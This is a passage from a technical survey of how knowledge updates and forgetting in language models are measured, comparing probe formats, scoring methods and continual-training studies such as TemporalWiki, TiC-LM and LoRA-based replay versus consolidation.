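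They considered using LAMA's hand-written templates, but more than half of their probes had no matching template. Instead they tried "light-tuning", which briefly trains the model on 500 other Wikidata facts in the same format. The training uses each fact only once, at a low learning rate, and is meant to teach the model the probe format without teaching it the test answers. This lowered the perplexities to between 105 and 177.

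They also had the tuned models generate answers and scored these by F1, a measure of word overlap. Precision (P) is the share of words in the model's answer that are in the right answer, and recall (R) is the share of words in the right answer that appear in the model's answer. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). If the right answer is "Liverpool F.C." and the model outputs "Liverpool", precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 out of 100. Every model averaged below 8 on unchanged facts and below 5 on changed ones.

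The table shows three ways of scoring the same models on the unchanged facts for August to September 2021.

| Model | Perplexity without tuning (lower is better) | Perplexity after light-tuning (lower is better) | F1 after light-tuning (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 386 | 117 | 6.98 |
| Trained on all of the newer Wikipedia | 379 | 124 | 4.68 |
| Trained only on new and changed text | 409 | 121 | 7.51 |

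Of the three models, perplexity without tuning ranks the one trained on all of Wikipedia first and the one trained only on new and changed text last. F1 reverses this order. Jang and colleagues described the overall trend across their methods as consistent. But for the model trained only on new and changed text, both perplexity columns suggest that the update damaged old knowledge, while F1 suggests that it did not.

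They trusted the untuned scores more, because the tuned results depended heavily on which 500 facts they had drawn. A different draw might well erase the half-point F1 difference between the first and third rows. Margatina and colleagues object in general to tuning a model before testing it. They argue that a model can overfit such a small sample, and that tuning adds its own biases to a test of what the model had stored beforehand.

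### Templates and their side effects

Margatina and colleagues wrote one template by hand for each relation in DynamicTempLAMA, such as "[object] is the head of the government of [subject]". Handwritten templates give natural sentences, but each relation is tested with only one wording.

In *BEAR*, Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) used three templates per relation and reported the average. They took some templates from LAMA, had GPT-4 suggest others, and picked the best by hand. For capital cities, the smaller BERT model's accuracy fell by about 80% when they replaced "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with a sentence about where a country has its "governmental seat". Far too few countries have their government outside the capital to explain the drop. Llama 2 models showed no drop. The researchers suspect that BERT's training text, which was mainly Wikipedia, included too few styles of writing.

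Writing templates by hand is slow for a dataset like WikiFactDiff, which has 675 relations, so Ammar Khodja and colleagues sampled triples about popular subjects and had ChatGPT write ten sentences for each. They kept the sentences that contained the subject and ended with the object, then replaced both with blanks. Some of the resulting templates were too specific, such as "Danish actress ___ was born in ___". To remove these, they kept only the five most frequent templates for each relation, since a template that suits every subject should come up more often.

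Filling in a template can also produce bad grammar, especially in languages where words change form. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, cite a Russian template that uses the masculine form of "was born" for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya. They compared probes made from templates with Google Translate's translations of the complete English sentences. Llama 2 7B had to rank the right answer above as many as 50 wrong ones.

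| Language | Filled-in templates | Translated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |

Both columns used the same model, so the gains of up to 9 points in the first three languages came from the probes, not extra knowledge. Likewise, an update that raised a Czech score by 9 points could have taught the model to handle clumsy sentences rather than new facts.

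*SWORD* (2026), which tests whether models reject false statements in different languages, uses Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of templates to write a separate sentence for each triple. Gemini is told not to add or change any facts. Writing each sentence separately should avoid most grammatical errors, but the wording then varies from fact to fact, so some facts may get easier sentences than others.

### Questions and unseen paraphrases

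Questions suit models trained to chat, but a triple often lacks the context needed to write a clear one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports an audit of 557 questions about obscure Wikidata facts. One was "In what year was Putnam founded?", which could refer to more than one Putnam. The audit also found that Wikidata still placed the streaming company Roku's headquarters in Los Gatos, although it had moved to San Jose in 2019. A model that answered San Jose would have been marked wrong.

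*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) requires every question to have exactly one correct answer, to make the expected type of answer clear, and to concern a fact that is stable over time. The last condition rules out facts that have changed, which a test of updating can include by putting a date in the question. The paper also varies how closely its questions repeat the source text, because a model may complete a sentence it was trained on but fail to answer a question that is worded differently.

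Wording matters even more after an update. If a tester edits a model with the sentence "The population of Japan is 125.44M" and then probes it with the same sentence, a correct answer may show only that the model has learned that sentence. Ammar Khodja and colleagues therefore make each edit with one template and test it with that template and four others. They call success with the original template "efficacy" and success with the others "generalization".

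*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) applies a similar check before its experiments, counting a fact as known only if the model correctly answers both the original question and an independent paraphrase. A tester could use this rule to choose control facts for an update, since it would remove many lucky guesses and many facts the model can recall in only one wording.

### Filling in the blank

LAMA's limit of one token per answer leaves only about 450 of the 8,500 items in an average quarter of DynamicTempLAMA. It also makes models hard to compare, because they split words differently. For example, "Togo" is one token in one version of BERT and two in another. Wiland and colleagues found that, of the names of 194 UN member countries, these two versions split 32% and 27%, while RoBERTa split 88%.

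To test longer answers, Margatina and colleagues gave the model one blank, then two, up to five. The model filled each series of blanks from left to right, taking account of the tokens it had already chosen. An item counted as correct if the model produced any acceptable answer.

Both methods were used on 11 versions of RoBERTa, each trained on Twitter posts up to a later quarter than the one before. With one-token answers, all versions scored about the same. With longer answers, newer versions scored gradually better. A tester who used only one-token answers would have concluded that two and a half years of extra text made no difference. The two methods also cover different facts, so the scoring may not be the only reason their results differ.

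One correct answer to "Alex Morgan plays for ___" is the United States women's national soccer team, which takes seven tokens, so even five blanks were too few.

### Scoring the likelihood of a given answer

A tester can also supply the answer and measure how likely it is under the model, as with perplexity. For models that generate text from left to right, a common measure is the sentence's log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Perplexity uses their average instead.

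BERT and RoBERTa use the text on both sides of a gap, so they don't have a log-likelihood in this sense. Margatina and colleagues instead used pseudo-log-likelihood, in which the tester hides one token at a time and adds up the log probabilities the model gives the hidden tokens. They applied it to the question of who heads the Italian government, where Mario Draghi replaced Giuseppe Conte in the first quarter of 2021. In their reported scores, lower means more likely.

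| RoBERTa trained on posts up to | Giuseppe Conte | Mario Draghi |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2020 | 3.8 | 33.3 |
| First quarter of 2021 | 3.5 | 22.7 |
| Second quarter of 2021 | 3.5 | 25.7 |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 3.8 | 23.8 |

Margatina and colleagues warn that word frequency can obscure which facts a model has stored. A model may give a name a higher probability because it consists of common words, whoever is in office. Conte remains far likelier than Draghi in every version, which seems to show that the later models were out of date, but word frequency could also explain the gap.

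Conte may also have benefited from having a longer name, which takes five tokens to Draghi's three. When the tester hides only one token of a long name, the model can often guess it from the others. Alex Morgan's two teams fit this explanation. Both were correct answers, but the national team, whose name takes seven tokens, scored 1.6, while Orlando Pride, whose name takes two, scored 307.3.

Comparing each name's scores across model versions is therefore more informative. Draghi's score improved by about a third in the quarter he took office, while Conte's barely changed. The median score over all facts didn't improve between those two versions, so the change is unlikely to reflect a generally better model. This suggests that the model had learned something about Draghi's appointment, though one example is weak evidence.

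### Ranking a fixed list of candidates

BEAR tests models with multiple-choice questions. For the capital of Uganda, for example, it makes one sentence for each candidate answer and ranks the sentences by the log-likelihood the model assigns them.

| Sentence | Log-likelihood | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Uganda is Kampala. | −6.2 | 1 |
| The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan. | −7.1 | 2 |
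| The capital of Uganda is Thimphu. | −8.4 | 3 |
| The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires. | −9.8 | 4 |

The model gets the item right if the true sentence ranks first. Answers can be any length and appear anywhere in the sentence, and the same test works for BERT and for models that write from left to right. When scoring a token with models like BERT, Wiland and colleagues also hide any later tokens in the same word, so that the model can't use them to guess it.

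Some multiple-choice tests divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, so that long answers don't score lower merely because they have more tokens. Wiland and colleagues found that this usually lowered accuracy. They explain why with the words "gift", which is one token, and "souvenir", which is three. Suppose "gift" has a log-likelihood of −3, and the tokens of "souvenir" have −4, −1 and 0, because the ending is obvious once the model has seen the beginning. The totals are −3 and −5, so "gift" is about seven times as likely. The averages are −3 and −1.7, so dividing by length ranks "souvenir" first.

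They also found that models like BERT did better when the score covered the whole sentence and not only the answer.

The choice of candidates also affects scores. In LAMA, "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72% of the items about continents, because Wikidata lists so many small Antarctic islands. A model can score well on these items by always giving that answer. In BEAR, each candidate is correct equally often within a relation. Random guessing scores 4.7% on BEAR's 7,731 items, compared with 19.9% for BERT-large and 66.9% for Llama 2 13B.

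BEAR is better suited to measuring stability than plasticity, because Wiland and colleagues left out relations they expected to change, such as where a person lives. To use the same method on changed facts, a tester has to include the outdated answer among the candidates. If the list for the British prime minister omits Keir Starmer, a model could rank Andy Burnham first even though it assigns Starmer a higher probability.

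### How much did BERT forget?

In *LM-PUB-QUIZ*, Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2025) compared blank-filling and ranking on a model that was losing knowledge. They trained BERT further on successive batches of scientific abstracts, mostly from physics, and tested it after each batch on LAMA's Wikidata probes. BERT's initial accuracy was 31.3% by blank-filling and 40.5% by ranking. The table shows how much of its initial score it kept.

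| Batches of abstracts | Blank-filling | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 72% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 4% | 39% |
| 4 | 4% | 39% |

BERT seems to have lost almost everything when scored by blank-filling, but to have kept more than a third when scored by ranking. Guessing explains only a small part of this gap. A model that guessed at random would keep almost none of its blank-filling score but about 10% of its ranking score. If we subtract the score expected from guessing, BERT still kept about 32% by ranking after four batches.

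Most of the rest probably comes from the kind of words BERT produced. After it was trained on the abstracts, its top three completions for "The native language of Marie Curie is ___" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". These words are typical of scientific writing, and they don't show whether the model still associates Curie with Polish. Ranking can detect that association because it restricts the candidate answers to languages.

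Ranking is therefore the better measure of whether a fact is still in the model. Blank-filling is closer to what a user would experience, since a user who gets the answer "discussed" isn't helped by the model ranking "Polish" above "French".

### When "prefers the new answer" means little

Tests of knowledge editing often compare only the new answer with the old one. Ammar Khodja and colleagues make this comparison in two ways. Let c be the sentence with a gap, o the old answer, o* the new one, and P* the probability under the edited model.

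- Efficacy success is 1 if P*(o* | c) > P*(o | c), and 0 otherwise.
- Efficacy difference is P*(o* | c) − P*(o | c).

They average both scores over all edits. For generalization, they calculate the same scores on the four other wordings and take the mean. The table applies the formulas to three imaginary models completing a sentence about the British prime minister.

| Model | Andy Burnham (new) | Keir Starmer (old) | Success | Difference |
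|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01 points |
| B | 30% | 25% | 1 | 5 points |
| C | 90% | 2% | 1 | 88 points |

All three count as successes, although model A would almost never name Burnham. The difference separates them, and it can approach 100 points only if the model gives the new answer a probability near 100%.

The success score can be misleading. Before any edit, GPT-J already ranked the new answer above the old one in 44.6% of cases, and in 44.4% with the other wordings. It can't have learned many of these changes, because its training text predates almost all of them. On average, it scored the new answers only 1.4 points lower than the old ones.

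The likely reason is that GPT-J often gave both answers a tiny probability, so small effects such as name frequency decided which scored higher. More than half of the different answers in this dataset are numbers, dates or other plain values. A model that hasn't memorized the exact population of Japan has little basis for ranking 125.96 million above 125.44 million. The small difference also suggests that many of the edits did not replace an old answer that the model had learned well.

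A tester should therefore compare a success score with 44.6%, not zero. An editing method that scored 60% would have changed the preference in a net of only about 15% of cases.

### The ratio of forgotten to gained facts

Testers usually want a single figure that covers both stability and plasticity. One such figure is the ratio of forgotten to gained facts that Jang and colleagues introduced in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*. Let I, U and N be the scores on invariant, updated and new facts, with 0 for the model before the update and 1 for the model after it. For a single update, the formula is

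ratio = max(0, I₀ − I₁) / [max(0, U₁ − U₀) + max(0, N₁ − N₀)].

If the denominator is zero, they record "no gain", the worst possible result. After several updates, they compare the latest model with each earlier one for which they have a test of forgetting. They add up the losses and gains separately, then divide the total loss by the total gain.

They trained T5 on recent news and scored its answers by exact match. Its score on invariant facts fell from 24.17 to 12.89. On updated facts it rose from 1.62 to 10.17, and on new facts from 1.88 to 3.77. The ratio is

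(24.17 − 12.89) / [(10.17 − 1.62) + (3.77 − 1.88)] = 11.28 / 10.44 = 1.08.

The formula uses percentage points and the three sets differ greatly in size, so this ratio doesn't mean that the model forgot roughly one fact for each one it gained. A loss of 11.28 points on 17,474 invariant facts is about 1,970 items, while the gains come to about 79 updated facts and 15 new ones, so the model lost about 21 items for each one it gained. Even that isn't the true rate, because the sizes of the sets reflect how hard it was to make the probes, not how many such facts the model knows. The formula's ratio means little on its own, but it is useful for comparing training methods on the same probes.

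Because of the zeros in the formula, the score also doesn't reflect a model's improvement on invariant facts or its decline on new facts.

### Averaging perplexities

For TemporalWiki, Jang and colleagues used a simpler summary, the plain average of the perplexities on unchanged and changed facts. Training on the new and changed text from August to September improved this average from 375 to 347, even though the model got worse on the facts it was meant to keep. Perplexity fell by 80 on changed facts but rose by 23 on unchanged ones.

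Each of the two perplexities is an average over individual facts, so a few very surprising strings can dominate it. Suppose a test has two facts with perplexities of 10 and 1,000, and an update changes these to 20 and 800. The average falls from 505 to 410, which looks like an improvement. If the tester instead averages the logarithms and converts back, the result rises from 100 to 126, because doubling the first perplexity outweighs a 20% cut in the second.

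*TiC-LM* averages the logarithms first in its tests on web pages and Wikipedia. For Wikipedia, it also scores only the proper nouns in changed or unchanged passages:

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ log P(noun | preceding text)],

where n is the number of proper-noun tokens. This concentrates on the words most likely to carry facts, and the model reads ordinary sentences instead of strings of labels.

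### A matrix of model dates and test dates

*TiC-LM* tests each month's model on text from every month, because a single score can't show when a model learned or lost something. It records the results in a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each month of text.

Text from some months is harder to predict, so each cell shows the "regret", which is the model's score minus that of a reference model trained on all the months together. The scores are logarithms of perplexity, so lower is better. Suppose the March model scores 2.60 on January's text and 2.61 on March's, while the reference model scores 2.50 and 2.60. The regrets are then 0.10 and 0.01, so the March model is much weaker on January's text relative to the reference model, even though its two scores are almost equal. The table shows a complete example with invented numbers.

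| Model trained up to | Test on January | Test on February | Test on March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| February | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| March | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

*TiC-LM* summarizes the matrix with three averages:

- The same-date score averages the diagonal, where the model and the test are from the same month: (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.01)/3 = 0.02.
- The backward score averages the cells below the diagonal, where the test is older than the model's latest training text: (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.06)/3 = 0.07.
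- The forward score averages the cells above the diagonal, where the test is newer: (0.10 + 0.16 + 0.13)/3 = 0.13.

In this example, the models learn each month well, lose some of it later and do worst on months they haven't reached. *TiC-LM* calls the second score "backward transfer", but Harmon and colleagues use that term for the share of answers that go from wrong to right.

The backward score doesn't show whether a model forgot January's text or never learned it. To find out, the tester has to read down the January column. The regret rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and then 0.10, so the model learned the text and then gradually forgot it. If the regret were 0.10 throughout, the model would have forgotten nothing. The backward score also averages over past months with equal weight, so last month's text counts as much as text from years ago, and *TiC-LM* covers 114 months.

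A tester could fill the same matrix with accuracy on probes about the facts that changed each month. The cells below the diagonal would then measure how well models retain updates. This requires models that answer enough probes correctly for a change to stand out. *TiC-LM*, which used models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, reports difficulty finding accuracy-based versions of its tests in which the differences stood out from the noise.

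## What does further training do to new and old facts?

Further training teaches models new facts, but they usually lose some old ones. How much they lose depends on what else is in the training data, how much of the model the training can change, and when the tester measures the loss. The last two factors can also change which of two methods looks better.

### Monthly updates to GPT-2

TemporalWiki, from 2022, tested whether a monthly update needs all of Wikipedia or only the text that has changed. Jang and colleagues started with their August 2021 version of GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and made four monthly updates, each continuing from the last. They compared two plain ways of doing this and four methods meant to reduce forgetting:

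- The first plain way trains on all of the newer Wikipedia.
- The second trains only on new and changed text.
- RecAdam uses the changed text but penalizes large changes to the weights.
- Mix-review adds random parts of the August Wikipedia to the changed text.
- LoRA uses the changed text, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.
- K-Adapter also freezes the original weights, and trains 103 million extra parameters.

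The table shows the perplexities after the first update (lower is better).

| Method | Hours per update | Unchanged facts | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 386.16 | 364.82 |
| All of Wikipedia | 24 | 379.43 | 360.46 |
| Changed text only | 2.5 | 409.31 | 284.34 |
| RecAdam | 4 | 358.10 | 253.07 |
| Mix-review | 6 | 337.59 | 274.91 |
| LoRA | 2 | 386.52 | 332.98 |
| K-Adapter | 2 | 340.47 | 297.39 |

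Training on changed text alone improved results on changed facts but somewhat worsened them on unchanged ones. Training on all of Wikipedia barely affected either, even though it included the same changed text. That text made up less than a tenth of the total, and Jang and colleagues suggest that the rest interfered with learning it. K-Adapter improved results on both kinds of fact, in this month and the three that followed.

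Jang and colleagues report that K-Adapter cut computation by a factor of 12, taking 2 hours compared with 24 for training on all of Wikipedia. Plain training on the changed text took slightly longer than K-Adapter and cut computation by a factor of nearly 10.

The next table gives the average of the two perplexities for each update.

| Method | Aug–Sep | Sep–Oct | Oct–Nov | Nov–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
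| No update | 375 | 386 | 386 | 405 |
| All of Wikipedia | 370 | 413 | 360 | 408 |
| Changed text only | 347 | 373 | 416 | 378 |
| RecAdam | 306 | 341 | 389 | 379 |
| Mix-review | 306 | 388 | 373 | 319 |
| LoRA | 360 | 365 | 387 | 385 |
| K-Adapter | 319 | 332 | 329 | 354 |

Training on changed text alone beat training on all of Wikipedia in every month except October–November, when it also did worse than no update at all. The updated model's perplexity on unchanged facts was higher than the original model's by 6%, 15%, 33% (in October–November) and 10% in successive months. Jang and colleagues conclude that forgetting grows with the number of updates, but the last month doesn't fit that trend.

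RecAdam had the best average in the first month, K-Adapter in the next two and Mix-review in the last. A researcher who had stopped after one update would have recommended RecAdam, which did worse than no update two months later.

K-Adapter may have improved on unchanged facts simply by becoming better at predicting the kind of names that appear in Wikipedia, since the changed text did not repeat most of these facts. The models also had low F1 scores after light-tuning, which shows that they could give few of the answers outright.

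### Do models know their own quarter best?

Jang and colleagues also tested each month's model on the changed facts of the other months. Models trained only on changed text generally did best when the training and test months matched. K-Adapter's performance dropped less when the months differed.

Margatina and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 11 quarterly versions of RoBERTa, trained on Twitter posts. They tested each version on the facts updated in its own quarter, the quarter before and the quarter after. Results varied between versions, but most often a version scored highest on facts from its own quarter.

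Differences in difficulty between quarters can't easily explain this. Nearly every quarter's facts served as the "own" set for one version, the "before" set for another and the "after" set for a third, so a hard set would have lowered all three kinds of score. The drop on the following quarter is expected, since the model had not trained on posts about those changes. The drop on the previous quarter is harder to explain because each version had also trained on the earlier posts. Forgetting could explain it, but so could chance, since each quarter had only about 160 updated facts.

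Scores on unchanged facts were about the same for all 11 versions. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the training data still included old posts, which protects against forgetting.

Later versions did not always score better. The median pseudo-log-likelihood score (lower means more likely) was about 22 for the version trained up to the third quarter of 2020, but about 26 for the next two. Margatina and colleagues suggest that the language on Twitter had shifted unusually far or that training had gone less well for those two versions.

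### A decade of web crawls

*TiC-LM* scaled the experiment up from 4 monthly updates to 113. The researchers first trained models with 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from a May 2013 web crawl. They then continued training on every later crawl in order, up to July 2024, dividing the remaining 330 billion tokens equally among those crawls. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one for every two years of crawls, which took 2.6 times as many tokens in total as the continued training.

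They began with TemporalWiki's method but tested the models on Wikipedia passages instead of Wikidata triples. Wikidata doesn't cover everything in Wikipedia, and the dates of their dumps don't always match, so the test became more varied when it no longer had to match the two. They also built questions and answers from Wikidata, but their models answered too few correctly. The final test has 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged passages for each of 61 months between 2014 and 2024, and scores models only on the proper nouns. It measures how well a model predicts names in context, but not which answer it would give to a question.

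The researchers tried two main remedies for forgetting. The first was replay, or training on old data again alongside the new. In the version shown below, half of each month's tokens come from the new crawl and half are drawn evenly from all the earlier ones. The second remedy was to lower the maximum learning rate from month to month. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so later crawls change the model less.

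The table shows the backward scores, which are the average regret on text from earlier months. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.082 means perplexity is about 8.5% higher than the reference model's.

| Training | General web text | Changed Wikipedia passages | Unchanged Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New crawls only | 0.082 | 0.018 | 0.026 |
| New crawls, falling learning rate | 0.058 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
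| Half replay | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Half replay, falling learning rate | −0.002 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| From scratch every two years | −0.003 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

On general web text, replay removed more than 90% of the backward loss. On Wikipedia there was much less loss to begin with, and lowering the learning rate reduced it more than replay did. With both replay and a lower learning rate, the continually trained model's results on Wikipedia matched or beat those of the series trained from scratch, and its results on web text came very close.

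Models also often did best on a given month's Wikipedia passages years after training on that month's crawl, even without replay. *TiC-LM* offers two explanations. One is that proper nouns may capture lasting facts, while ordinary web text also changes from year to year in things like formatting. The other is that later crawls may contain the same facts, because Wikipedia's content can take time to reach the crawl. The second explanation fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that outdated copies of Wikipedia articles keep appearing in new crawls. If new crawls repeat old facts, developers have less need to replay them.

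Testers should consider this delay when interpreting scores, because a model that does poorly on last month's changes may learn them from later crawls without any special effort. But if a fact has changed again by then, the answer it learns will be outdated.

Replay helped with questions about mathematics, where old web pages are still useful, but it made models worse at predicting the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library first released in 2016. Half of the replayed text came from a period when PyTorch was new or did not yet exist.

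### Dated changes from 2024 and 2025

Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, tested training on real-world changes from January 2024 to October 2025. They extracted dated changes from Wikipedia for ten fields in which facts change often, such as company leadership and football transfers, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them with LoRA. The table shows the share of answers that matched exactly.

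| Questions about | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A fact from before 2024 | 45.95% | 35.14% |
| One change in 2024–2025 | 11.31% | 71.15% |
| Several changes to one subject | 1.38% | 4.13% |
| Changes to several subjects | 1.69% | 10.17% |
| Common misconceptions | 45.53% | 40.27% |

The model learned most of the individual changes. It could answer "Who was the world's richest person on August 20, 2025?", but it could rarely list everyone who held that position during 2024, even though that answer combines several facts of the same kind. A probe that tests one object at a time would not detect this failure.

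The loss on older facts is large but uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 111 questions, so the drop would be about 12 questions. The older facts are also a demanding control because they come from the same fields as the changes. For example, a model that has just learned who is the richest person in 2025 may well get the answer for 2014 wrong.

### One invented fact after another

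The wording of the training data strongly affects how long a model retains new facts. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (July 2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught the open model Qwen3 4B twenty invented facts, one after another. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact with either one sentence repeated in two formats or 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After the twentieth fact, they asked the model new questions about the first nineteen.

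The model answered 1% of questions correctly when every fact had been taught through repetition, and 46% when every fact had been taught through varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, accuracy was 2.9% and 36.8%.

To find out why, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, and varied the method separately for the first fact and the later ones.

| First fact taught by | Ten later facts by repetition | Ten later facts by varied examples |
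|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

O'Neill and colleagues found that whether the first fact survived depended on how they taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they taught the first one. A developer's careful training in January therefore does not protect the facts taught then from careless training in June. The reason may be the size of the updates, since repetition moved the weights further overall and the researchers did not control for this.

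In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, the fact's sentence kept a median of 69% of its original increase in log-probability. Testing with a likelihood-based probe would therefore suggest that much of the knowledge remained, even though an answer-based probe would detect none. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later.

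Training on varied examples also lowered the model's score on 100 unrelated tasks, mostly mathematics and general knowledge, from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts. Most of the invented facts contradicted what the model had learned before, so training on a real change, such as a new prime minister, might do less damage.

### What news questions gain and lose

Training on a large body of new web text causes less net forgetting than training on a short list of facts. Öncel and colleagues trained their six open models on 6 billion tokens of educational web pages, all crawled after the models' cutoffs. The table shows their results on multiple-choice questions about the news, as percentages of all questions. "Gained" means an answer went from wrong to right, and "lost" means the reverse.

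| Model | Before cutoff: gained / lost | Net | After cutoff: gained / lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.8 / 5.7 | +2.0 | 11.8 / 6.0 | +5.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 15.1 / 11.7 | +3.4 | 11.3 / 8.2 | +3.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.9 / 4.0 | −1.0 | 6.2 / 1.5 | +4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 / 3.7 | +1.1 | 5.2 / 2.1 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.2 / 10.8 | −2.6 | 8.8 / 2.4 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.7 / 1.6 | +0.2 | 2.3 / 1.1 | +1.2 |

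All six models improved on news from after their cutoffs, and five improved more on it than on older news. Öncel and colleagues attribute the small size of the net losses on older news to the training data. Only 30–40% of the web addresses in these crawls were new, so training on the rest may have unintentionally replayed old content.

Some of the gain may not come from learning new facts. Öncel and colleagues made more questions from pages published after their last crawl, so the models could not have read about those events. Five of the six models still improved. Their average gain was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the main questions about news after the cutoff. The researchers present this as evidence that the models had not just memorized pages. It also suggests that much of the main gain could come from better handling of the questions or more familiarity with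 current topics.

Across 191 results from different models, learning rates and other settings, gains and losses tended to rise together, with about 0.6 answers lost for each additional answer gained. Changes in lucky guesses probably contribute to this pattern. Moderate learning rates gave the best balance of gains and losses. At low rates the models learned little, and at the highest rates they lost as many answers as they gained, or more.

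Two other results suggest that updates could need less data and less training. Training on a larger collection of 40 billion tokens, with lower average quality, gave hardly better results than training on the 6-billion-token collection. Scores also stopped improving within the first third of training in the two models for which the researchers tracked this.

Öncel and colleagues argue that models initially trained on less text, such as Gemma and OLMo, learn more from an update than the heavily trained Llama models. The multiple-choice results don't fit that claim well, because Llama 3.2 3B had the largest net gain on recent news.

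### Rank, replay and consolidation

In September 2026, Choi returned to probes from Wikidata and found that the choice of test date and one technical setting could each reverse a comparison. Choi updated small models every month for 24 months, mainly with LoRA.

LoRA's main setting is its rank, r. A weight matrix with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns contains about 4.2 million numbers. LoRA keeps these fixed and trains two thin matrices, one with 2,048 rows and r columns, the other with r rows and 2,048 columns. Their product is a full-sized matrix, which LoRA adds to the original. At rank 8 there are 32,768 numbers to train, and at rank 72 there are 294,912. A higher rank gives the update more capacity to store new facts, but also to disturb old ones.

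Choi compared two ways of using these added matrices, which together form an adapter:

- Cumulative replay trains one adapter every month on all the changed facts so far.
- Periodic consolidation uses two adapters. A small one, of rank 8, learns only the new facts each month. Every six months, a larger one, of rank 64, trains on the whole history.

Consolidation takes less computation than replay. If training on one month's facts counts as one unit of work, replay takes 1 unit in the first month, 2 in the second and 24 in the last, for a total of 300. Consolidation takes 6, 12, 18 and 24 units in its four large sessions, plus 1 unit each month for the small adapter, for a total of 84. Replay therefore takes 3.6 times as much work by this count, and Choi measured a ratio of 3.5 in computing time.

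The main measure was retention of updates, which is accuracy on the facts taught in all months so far. The questions were multiple-choice, with wrong answers taken from the same relation. In a smaller test of 200 changed facts, the model scored about 0.40 without any training.

### How the date changes the winner

With Llama 3.2 1B and replay at rank 8, replay led consolidation by 4.9 points in month 23, but consolidation led by 13.1 points in month 24. Both months used the same kind of models and questions, but month 24 came right after one of the large training sessions. Consolidation averaged 0.973 in the months with a session and 0.868 in the others, when the small adapter gradually lost earlier facts.

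Consolidation led by an average of 4.0 points over all 24 months. Reporting only the final month would have made that lead look more than three times as large.

A final score can also hide differences within one method. Choi ran consolidation with sessions every 3, 6 and 12 months. All three schedules include a session in month 24, when each scored about 0.969. Their averages over the 24 months were 0.943, 0.885 and 0.813, because frequent sessions made a large difference for most of the two years.

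### How the rank changes the winner

Replay at rank 8 was at a disadvantage because the two consolidation adapters have a combined rank of 72. Choi therefore repeated the comparison with higher ranks for replay and left consolidation unchanged. In the table, retention and stability are averages over the 24 months. The last two columns show consolidation's lead in retention, in points, and negative values mean replay led.

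| Replay's rank | Replay's retention | Replay's stability | Lead in month 24 | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.846 | 0.739 | +13.1 | +4.0 |
| 16 | 0.911 | 0.740 | +6.9 | −2.5 |
| 32 | 0.953 | 0.723 | +1.6 | −6.7 |
| 64 | 0.976 | 0.702 | −0.6 | −9.1 |
| 72 | 0.979 | 0.682 | −0.4 | −9.3 |

Consolidation averaged 0.885 for retention and 0.646 for stability, and replay beat it on both from rank 16 upwards. In the final month, however, consolidation still scored higher at ranks 16 and 32, and the two methods appeared tied at ranks 64 and 72, even though replay was about 9 points better on average at those ranks.

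Raising replay's rank from 8 to 72 increased retention by 13 points and lowered stability by nearly 6 points. The step from 8 to 16, however, increased retention by 6.5 points without reducing stability. Choi ran the three middle ranks only once each, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

Choi gives no stability score for the model before further training, so the table shows that rank 72 caused more forgetting than rank 8, but not how much either caused. If the original score was 0.75, rank 8 caused almost no forgetting, but if it was 0.90, both ranks caused a good deal.

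The reversal also appeared with new wordings of the questions and in another model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. In that model, consolidation led rank-8 replay by an average of 5.0 points but trailed rank-72 replay by 11.6. In Llama 3.2 3B, consolidation led rank-8 replay by only 0.6 points, and Choi did not test rank 72. The advantage of consolidation may therefore shrink in larger models, even compared with the weaker rank-8 replay.

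Choi recommends choosing a range of dates, ranks and wordings in advance and calling a method the best only if it leads across the whole range. None of TemporalWiki's methods met that standard either, and the study covered only four months, too few to show whether the order of the methods would become stable.

Some of the high scores come from the design of the test. The models were trained directly on the changed facts, in the same sentences that half of the test used, and then chose answers from a short list. A model that had to learn the same facts from news articles and state them without a list to choose from would probably score much lower.

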